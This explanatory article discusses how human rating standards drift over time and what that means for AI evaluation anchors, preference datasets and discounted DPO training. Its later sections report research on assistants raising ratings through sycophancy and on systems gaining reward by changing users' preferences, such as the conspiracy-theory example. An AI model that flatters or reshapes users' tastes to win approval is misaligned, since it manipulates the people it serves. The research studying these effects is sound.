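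These calculations assume that ratings are independent, but they usually aren't. If one strict person rates 50 answers, all 50 ratings will tend to be low. When Camp and colleagues repeated Google's tests, each of which had about 1,000 ratings, scores differed by an average of 0.068 points. That is 2.8 times the 0.024 predicted by the usual method, which treats ratings as independent. Because precision grows with the square root of the number of ratings, 1,000 of these ratings were only as precise as about 125 independent ones. For side-by-side choices, errors were only 1.7 times as large as predicted, so 1,000 choices were as precise as about 360 independent ones.

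The number of ratings needed depends on how many answers each person rates and how much people differ in strictness. If each rater judges *m* answers, and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the researcher needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many ratings as if all ratings were independent. Suppose 1,000 independent ratings would be enough. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.1, the researcher needs about 2,900 ratings from 145 people. With 5 answers each and the same correlation, the researcher needs about 1,400 ratings from 280 people.

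A study can use fewer raters if the same people return, because the researcher can compare each person's new ratings with their earlier ones, and someone who has always been strict will not be mistaken for evidence of drift. The study should also include many fixed answers. If a thousand people rated only one answer, they could show precisely that its ratings had fallen, but the cause might be something peculiar to that answer.

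### When anchors mislead

Returning raters may recognise an anchor and repeat the rating they remember giving it, which would hide a real change. They may also rate it higher because it is familiar, or lower because they are tired of it. The researcher can leave several months between rounds, show each person different anchors, and hold some back for later rounds. If ratings from returning raters shift much more or less between rounds than ratings from new raters, memory may be part of the reason.

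An answer that correctly named the current prime minister in 2024 may be wrong in 2026, and raters who then reject it are applying the same standard as before. Similarly, code can stop working when a library it uses changes. Answers to questions about arithmetic, grammar or a supplied text are less likely to become wrong, but using only such questions would miss changes in how people judge answers about news or recent products. The researcher should check every fixed answer before each round. If one is no longer correct, the researcher should also remove its ratings from earlier rounds, so that both periods cover the same answers.

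Raters may also recognise that an answer is old. Someone who sees "as an AI language model" may guess that an early chatbot wrote the answer and mark it down. Frequent users are especially likely to notice, since they recognise machine-written text well. But people may also have come to dislike such phrases in any answer, which is the kind of taste shift the anchors should detect. Researchers could show some raters the original and others a copy with the dated phrases removed. If the original's ratings fall and the copy's do not, the phrases are responsible. Asking raters afterwards how old they thought the answer was would help to show whether they disliked the phrases themselves or the age they suggested.

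The other answers in a test can change how people use the rating scale, even if the anchors stay the same. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary of later work by Le Maguer, King and Harte, reports that mean opinion scores were sensitive to better and worse systems in the same test. The researchers suggest more robust methods such as MUSHRA, in which listeners rate several versions together, including a reference recording and one or more fixed anchors. But Cooper and Yamagishi describe an earlier experiment in which even MUSHRA scores changed depending on whether the other clips were mostly good or mostly bad, although the anchors were the same.

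To measure this effect, a researcher could randomly divide the raters into two groups. One would see the anchors among this year's answers, and the other would see them among the same saved answers as in the first round. Suppose acceptance of the anchors falls from 80% to 70% in the first group but only to 76% in the second. Then 4 points of the fall came from the standards raters brought with them and would be evidence of standard drift. The other 6 came from the better answers around the anchors.

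The effect may be smaller for AI answers than for voices. On Chatbot Arena, visitors did not judge answers more harshly right after a comparison that included a strong model. But they mostly rejected answers in pairs and had no five-point scale, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would score single answers.

After a taste shift, no single correction will suit every model. Suppose half of the anchors are long answers and half are short, and raters accepted 80% of each last year. This year they accept 78% of the long ones and 62% of the short ones. The average has fallen to 70%, as in the earlier example, so the simple correction would again add 10 points to the new version's 78%.

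If the assistant writes long answers, however, the right correction is only 2 points, so its score by last year's standard is 80%, down 2 points from 82%. If it writes short answers, the right correction is 18 points, so its score is 96%, up 14 points. The 6-point gain from the simple correction would be wrong in both cases.

The researcher could correct long and short answers separately, but people's tastes in tone, formatting or caution may also have changed. Correcting for each extra feature takes more anchors and ratings. A change may also concern a feature that no anchor has, such as a new way for assistants to show their sources. People's choices between anchors can at least show that tastes have changed. If people now prefer different answers within the same pairs, the researcher should report results for each kind of answer rather than rely on one corrected score.

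### Whether to correct for higher standards

A corrected score can hide a real change in what people need, so Chen and colleagues recommend publishing the raw score too. Suppose someone who used to check an assistant's meeting summaries against their own notes now sends them straight to colleagues. A summary with one small error was good enough before but no longer is, even though the prompt and the answer are the same.

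In the worked example, the corrected score shows that the new version is better than the old one, so the developer should not undo its changes. The raw score shows that people now reject 22% of the assistant's answers, up from 18%, so their expectations have risen more than the assistant has improved. The developer could also ask raters why they rejected an anchor that earlier raters had accepted. Answers such as "I would have to check this before sending it" would suggest a new need, while "other assistants do this better" would suggest that raters were comparing the anchor with answers from other assistants.

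## Preference datasets that outlive the standards behind them

A *preference dataset* is a collection of human ratings or choices that developers use to train a model. It can stay in use for years, and over that time the people who supplied the ratings may start to judge answers differently.

If people have only become stricter, their old choices between two answers are still useful, but their old thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can teach a model something false. If their tastes have changed, both kinds of rating can mislead. It isn't clear how often either happens. People often change their answers when they face the same choice again within days, but much of this may be inconsistency rather than a real change in taste. Methods that give old ratings less weight have done well in tests, but the tests used simulated changes in preference.

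### Old answers and old verdicts

A stored rating consists of an answer and a verdict on it, and either can go out of date.

Answers in preference datasets go out of date when models improve. *StalePO* (2026) describes the problem in machine translation, where companies pay people to correct a model's output and then train on the corrections. A company that translates millions of segments a month can't afford new corrections for each new model. Because people edit the old model's translations, their corrections keep much of its wording. A newer model's translations are typically better in most respects, but the old corrections are still better in the few respects where the new model is weak. If the new model simply learned to imitate the corrections, it could get worse overall.

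Leaderboards can also become outdated. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Singh and others that old comparisons stop representing current performance as prompts change and models are retired. This would be true even if every voter kept the same standard. Facts also change, so an answer that raters rightly approved in 2023 may be wrong now.

A preference rating goes out of date when raters' standards drift. A developer can check for drift by having raters judge the same anchor items at different times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such drift among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits.

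If a dataset's answers are old but the standard for judging them hasn't changed, a developer needs ratings of newer answers, and it doesn't matter much who gives them. If the standard has changed, new ratings of the old answers would also help.

### How stricter raters can make formatting look bad

A shift in raters' threshold for a good answer harms absolute ratings more than relative ones, because a reward model trained on relative ratings learns only the differences between scores.

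With absolute ratings, the rater's strictness becomes part of the label. That would matter less if old and new answers were alike, but answers also change over time. In an invented example, raters accept 80% of answers in 2024 and 60% in 2026, and formatting makes no difference to them in either year. The assistant uses much more formatting in 2026:

| Year | Plain answers accepted | Formatted answers accepted |
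|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| 2026 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Both years | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |

A reward model trained without the dates would learn that formatting lowers the chance of approval by 12 percentage points, when the gap exists only because stricter raters judged most of the formatted answers. This error can reverse a real preference. If raters in both years accepted formatted answers 5 points more often than plain ones, the pooled approval rates would be 69% for formatted answers and 76% for plain ones, so formatting would still appear to lower approval.

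Adding the date to the reward model would fix this example, because the model could compare plain and formatted answers from the same year. But this works only if each year has both kinds. If every answer in 2024 were plain and every answer in 2026 were formatted, the developer could not separate the effect of formatting from the effect of stricter raters using the existing ratings, and would have to collect new ratings of the old answers.

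Relative ratings would avoid the problem as long as each rater judged both answers on the same occasion. In the PRISM dataset from 2023, people scored up to four answers to the same prompt together, so a strict person would tend to score all of them lower. But if a developer paired a score from 2024 with one from 2026, the difference in strictness would affect the comparison again.

A change in taste affects both kinds of rating. Suppose 70% of raters chose the longer of two answers in 2024, and only 30% do so in 2026. A reward model trained on equal numbers of choices from each year would learn that length doesn't matter, although it mattered in both years. If 80% of the choices came from 2024, the model would predict that 62% of people prefer the longer answer, when most people now prefer the shorter one. Knowing the dates helps only if the reward model can learn a different preference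 for each period, since lowering every score by the same amount would not change which answer scores higher.

### Real change and inconsistency

These examples are based on the assumption that people's standards changed. But a person may also give different answers to the same question because they were tired, misread something or had no strong preference.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled.

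The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who guessed every time would do so about 34% of the time over three sessions, which is below 50% because even a guesser gives one answer more often than the other. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

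People changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes aren't just random noise, but noise would produce the same pattern. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses an option that scores 2 points higher 88% of the time, but one that scores 0.2 points higher only 55% of the time. They would therefore change their answer more often on the harder choice even if their preferences stayed the same.

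The repeated pairs could help separate the two. If people give different answers 15% of the time within a session and 18% several days apart, only the extra 3 points suggest that something changed between sessions. However, the 6% to 20% range combines repeats within and across sessions.

There is better evidence that people changed how they weighed the features. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often two of these models agreed on new pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions increased (correlation −0.12). Steady inconsistency in people's answers wouldn't explain this decline, because it would lower agreement by the same amount however long the gap.

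The researchers also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. Among the 153 people whose answers and statistical models were both less stable than the median, prediction errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four tests, and the fourth result was just short of significance. The increase was smaller for everyone else. Someone who is merely inconsistent should be about equally hard to predict over time, so the rising errors suggest that some people's way of deciding changed.

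People's standards may not have changed for good reasons. The most consistent people came to rely on fewer features, which could mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired of reading about eight features. Keswani and colleagues think a developer should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but a developer can't tell them apart from a record of choices. They suggest asking people for their reasons.

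The study lasted at most about two weeks and did not involve AI answers. It shows that a single round of ratings can be quite inconsistent, but not how a year of using an assistant affects people's standards.

### Ratings that were still useful after two years

PRISM-X covers a much longer period. When the PRISM participants returned in 2025, they compared four models without knowing which was which. Kirk and colleagues had trained two of them on the 2023 ratings. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned each participant's own preferences. The remaining two were the original model and one given a written description of the user.

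| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each person's ratings | 31.8% | 5.8 points higher |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 4.3 points higher |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | 3.6 points lower |

The old ratings were therefore still useful, even though most participants now used AI much more often. But this doesn't show that their standards had stayed the same. The trained versions didn't exist in 2023, so there is no earlier result to compare with. If the personal version would have had a 10-point advantage in 2023, its 5.8-point advantage in 2025 would mean the old ratings had lost much of their value.

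The personal version's lead over the pooled one, only about 1.5 points out of 100, is also hard to interpret. Participants may have wanted much the same things, their individual tastes may have changed since 2023, or the training method may not have captured those tastes well.

Most participants still endorsed the descriptions of a good assistant they had written in 2023, but 46.8% chose to edit them. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, though they averaged 121 characters, about the length of a sentence, in descriptions that were only two to five sentences long.

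Any test of whether people's preferences change over two years also has to allow for how inconsistently they answer within a few minutes. Participants in 2025 scored the four models and ranked them after the same conversations, and the model they scored highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time. If they judged the same conversations again two years later and picked the same favourite 65% of the time, that would be little evidence that their tastes had changed.

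### Giving recent ratings more weight

A developer that believes tastes have changed could throw away its old ratings, but it would then have less data to learn from. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping them but giving them less weight as they age. The method builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common way to train an assistant without a separate reward model. DPO trains the assistant to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model.

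Ordinary DPO assumes that preferences don't change. Son and colleagues instead let the score of an answer depend on time:

probability of preferring A to B at time *t* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(A, *t*) − *r*(B, *t*))</sup>)

Here *r*(A, *t*) is how much people value answer A at time *t*. The developer wants to know the current values but has mostly older choices to learn from. The method, called non-stationary DPO, gives a choice made *k* time steps before the latest one a weight of *γ*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. When *γ* is 1, every choice counts equally, as in ordinary DPO.

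Son and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per time step in several experiments. Their time steps were abstract, but if each were a month, a choice would keep 54% of its original weight after one year and 29% after two.

Discounting older choices makes the data less precise. With 100 months of data, equal numbers of choices in each month and a *γ* of 0.95, the weighted data would be about as precise as 38 or 39 months of equally weighted data. That loss is worthwhile if the older choices would mislead the model, but not if they are still correct.

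In theory, the best discount depends on how much preferences have changed. For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues derive *γ* = 1 − √(*B*/(*dT*)), where *B* is an upper limit on the total change, *d* is the number of features in the model and *T* is the number of time steps. If *d* is 10 and *T* is 100, raising *B* from 2.5 to 10 lowers *γ* from 0.95 to 0.90. The formula assumes that the developer knows *B*, which would be hard to estimate without something like repeated ratings of anchor items.

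The method did well in experiments with a version of Llama 2. In one, the training data began with opinions from people in the United States and gradually shifted to opinions from people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary DPO predicted the final preferences correctly about 55% of the time, and the discounted version more than 60%. In another, the labels gradually shifted from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, and discounting improved accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When preferences didn't change, the discounted version did as well as ordinary DPO.

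These experiments simulated drift instead of measuring how real people's preferences changed. Son and colleagues switched from one country's opinions to another's, or from one automated judge's labels to another's, and assigned the dates themselves. *PREFER* (2026), which adapts review summaries to a user's interests, also tested its response to drift with simulated preferences. Simulations are useful because the researchers know the right answer, but they can't show which discount would suit real ratings.

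The simulated changes were also very large. In a test that switched suddenly between two automated judges, discounting old choices helped mainly when the judges disagreed on more than 70% of the pairs, and made little difference otherwise. Nobody has found such a large reversal among people who rate AI answers. On Chatbot Arena, visitors became stricter in 2024, but when they picked a winner, they still chose the stronger model as often as before. Discounting old choices there would have thrown away useful data without correcting much.

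Age is only a rough guide to which ratings are out of date. People's views on how warm an assistant should sound may change within a year, but their views on a wrong sum probably won't. A developer could therefore discount old ratings of tone and keep old ratings of arithmetic at full weight. If the problem is that raters are inconsistent, rather than that their standards have changed, the developer should keep all the old ratings at full weight, because recent ratings are just as inconsistent and averaging more ratings gives a better estimate.

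### When the assistant changes what people like

Training on users' latest ratings can help a developer keep up with changes in taste. But if an assistant's style affects what its users like, this training could also push the style and users' tastes further in the same direction.

An invented example shows how. Let *x* be the amount of some style in an assistant's answers, such as length or flattery, and *w* the amount that people want. Suppose the ratings exaggerate what people want by 2 points, so the developer aims for *w* + 2. In each round of training, the assistant moves halfway toward that target, while people's taste moves halfway toward the style they have just been using:

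new *x* = *x* + ½(*w* + 2 − *x*)

new *w* = *w* + ½(*x* − *w*)

Both start at 0:

| Round | Style if taste stays fixed | Style if taste adapts | Taste if it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 5.50 | 4.50 |

If taste is fixed, the style levels off at *w* + 2, leaving answers somewhat longer or more flattering than people want. If taste adapts, the style grows by 0.5 every round after the first and never levels off. People's tastes shift with it, so people don't become more dissatisfied. The two paths are identical for the first two rounds, so a developer might not notice the difference early on.

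Without the 2-point bias, nothing would move in this example. If people adapted only a twentieth of the way each round, the style would eventually grow by about 0.09 a round. If their taste also moved a quarter of the way back toward its starting point each round, perhaps because they got bored, the style would level off at 6.

PRISM-X provides evidence for one part of the loop, in which training increases the traits that raters reward. An automated grader scored the models from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training on the 2023 ratings raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and attempts to build a relationship with the user by 0.63. People rated conversations with more of these traits higher, and this held after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating about 2.3 points higher out of 100.

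The training also made answers more specific. People rated answers 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity, a larger increase than for sycophancy. Ratings can therefore reinforce good qualities as well as questionable ones. The feedback loop also depends on people coming to want more of a style because they have used it. The evidence for this is much weaker, and Kirk and colleagues did not test it.

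People seem to adapt their writing to the model they are using. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) studied 169,620 prompts for Midjourney, a service that makes images from written descriptions. They grouped the prompts into 107,051 sequences in which a user seemed to be trying for a single image. When a user requested a larger version of an image, the researchers took this as a sign that the user liked it.

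Prompts that led to such a request averaged 16.7 words, compared with 14.8 for the others. They also contained slightly more "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which are popular with Midjourney users but add little to the description of a scene. In the 645 sequences with at least ten prompts, users wrote longer prompts and used more magic words as they went on.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations and find some support for both. Users may have realised they had left out details, or they may have learned what kind of language gets better images from Midjourney. In the second case, the prompts would partly reflect the model's peculiarities. A new model trained on them could end up responding best to the same artificial language, which people would then have to keep using.

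The effects were small. A classifier that saw only the prompt could tell whether the user had liked the image 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Short prompts also tended to get longer and long ones shorter, and the researchers suggest that users were converging on a good length. But chance could produce much the same pattern, because a prompt that happens to be unusually short will probably be followed by a longer one.

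The study measured how people wrote prompts, not how they judged images. Someone may add "8K" to every prompt and still want the same kind of picture as before. The study therefore supports the concern that data from people who have used a model can contain habits they learned from it, but it doesn't show that their tastes changed.

### Whose standard to train on

If an assistant changes people's tastes, better measurement won't tell a developer whether to serve the old taste or the new one. The developer may also benefit from the change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system can improve its results by serving people better, or by changing which people it serves or what they want. They warn that this can happen whenever developers train on human feedback, since one way to improve ratings is to make people easier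 to satisfy.

They showed how a small change in training could cause this, using a simulated news recommender whose users' interests changed in response to what they saw. They added an outer stage of training that ran several copies of the recommender at once and repeatedly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. Users' interests then changed earlier, faster and further, although the measure of success was the same. Each copy was learning only to predict the next click, but the outer stage could favour copies that had changed their users in ways that improved their results.

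The researchers designed this simple simulation so that recommendations would affect interests. But a company that releases several versions of an assistant, waits a few months and keeps the one with the best ratings is making a similar selection. It could unintentionally choose the version that had changed its users' tastes the most.

Krueger and colleagues do not want systems to keep people's preferences fixed, because people may change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence, and preventing that would also be manipulation. They tried to remove the incentive to change users' preferences by moving copies of the system between groups of users, so that a copy would not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in their simplest tests but not in the news recommender.

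Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which preferences a system should serve when it can affect them. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and the system loses 100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist. From then on he likes them, and the system gains 100 points each time it shows him one. A system scored on Bob's satisfaction at each step therefore does best by converting him if it has at least three steps.

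A system that serves Bob's original preferences would leave him alone. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he liked, it would keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find a serious problem with each:

| Preferences the system serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system can gain by making people easier to please |
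| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Those the person had at the start | People may get stuck with preferences they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve their preferences |
| Those at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | There may be almost nothing useful the system can do |
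| Those in the next moment only | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off at once |
| One set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| Every set the person might come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that suits them all |

Suppose a developer has stored a user's ratings from 2024, when the user chose short answers. After two years with the developer's wordy assistant, the user now chooses long ones. Training on the 2024 ratings would give the user an assistant they no longer like, but training on the 2026 ratings would let the developer's earlier design help decide what counts as a good answer. Regular retraining doesn't avoid this influence, because users whose taste has changed will sincerely ask for more of the same.

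Son and colleagues treat current preferences as the right ones to learn, and acknowledge that people will keep using the trained model after those preferences are no longer current. Favoring current preferences seems reasonable when tastes change for outside reasons, such as new information, but it is harder to defend when the assistant caused the change. A developer can also decide that some ratings shouldn't count, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update that early users had seemed to like.

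Carroll and colleagues doubt that any rule will give the right answer in every case, but they are cautiously optimistic. Even without a theory of which wishes count, people can help friends whose wishes change, and an assistant might make similarly acceptable compromises.

A developer could approximate the table's most cautious goal for a change in style by having newcomers and experienced users judge the same answers, as suggested for GPT-4o and GPT-5. If 60% of experienced users preferred the new style but only 40% of newcomers did, the developer would keep the old one. This would stop an assistant from winning approval only by changing its users' tastes. But it could also block improvements that people need time to appreciate, such as a layout that seems cluttered at first but makes sources easier to check.
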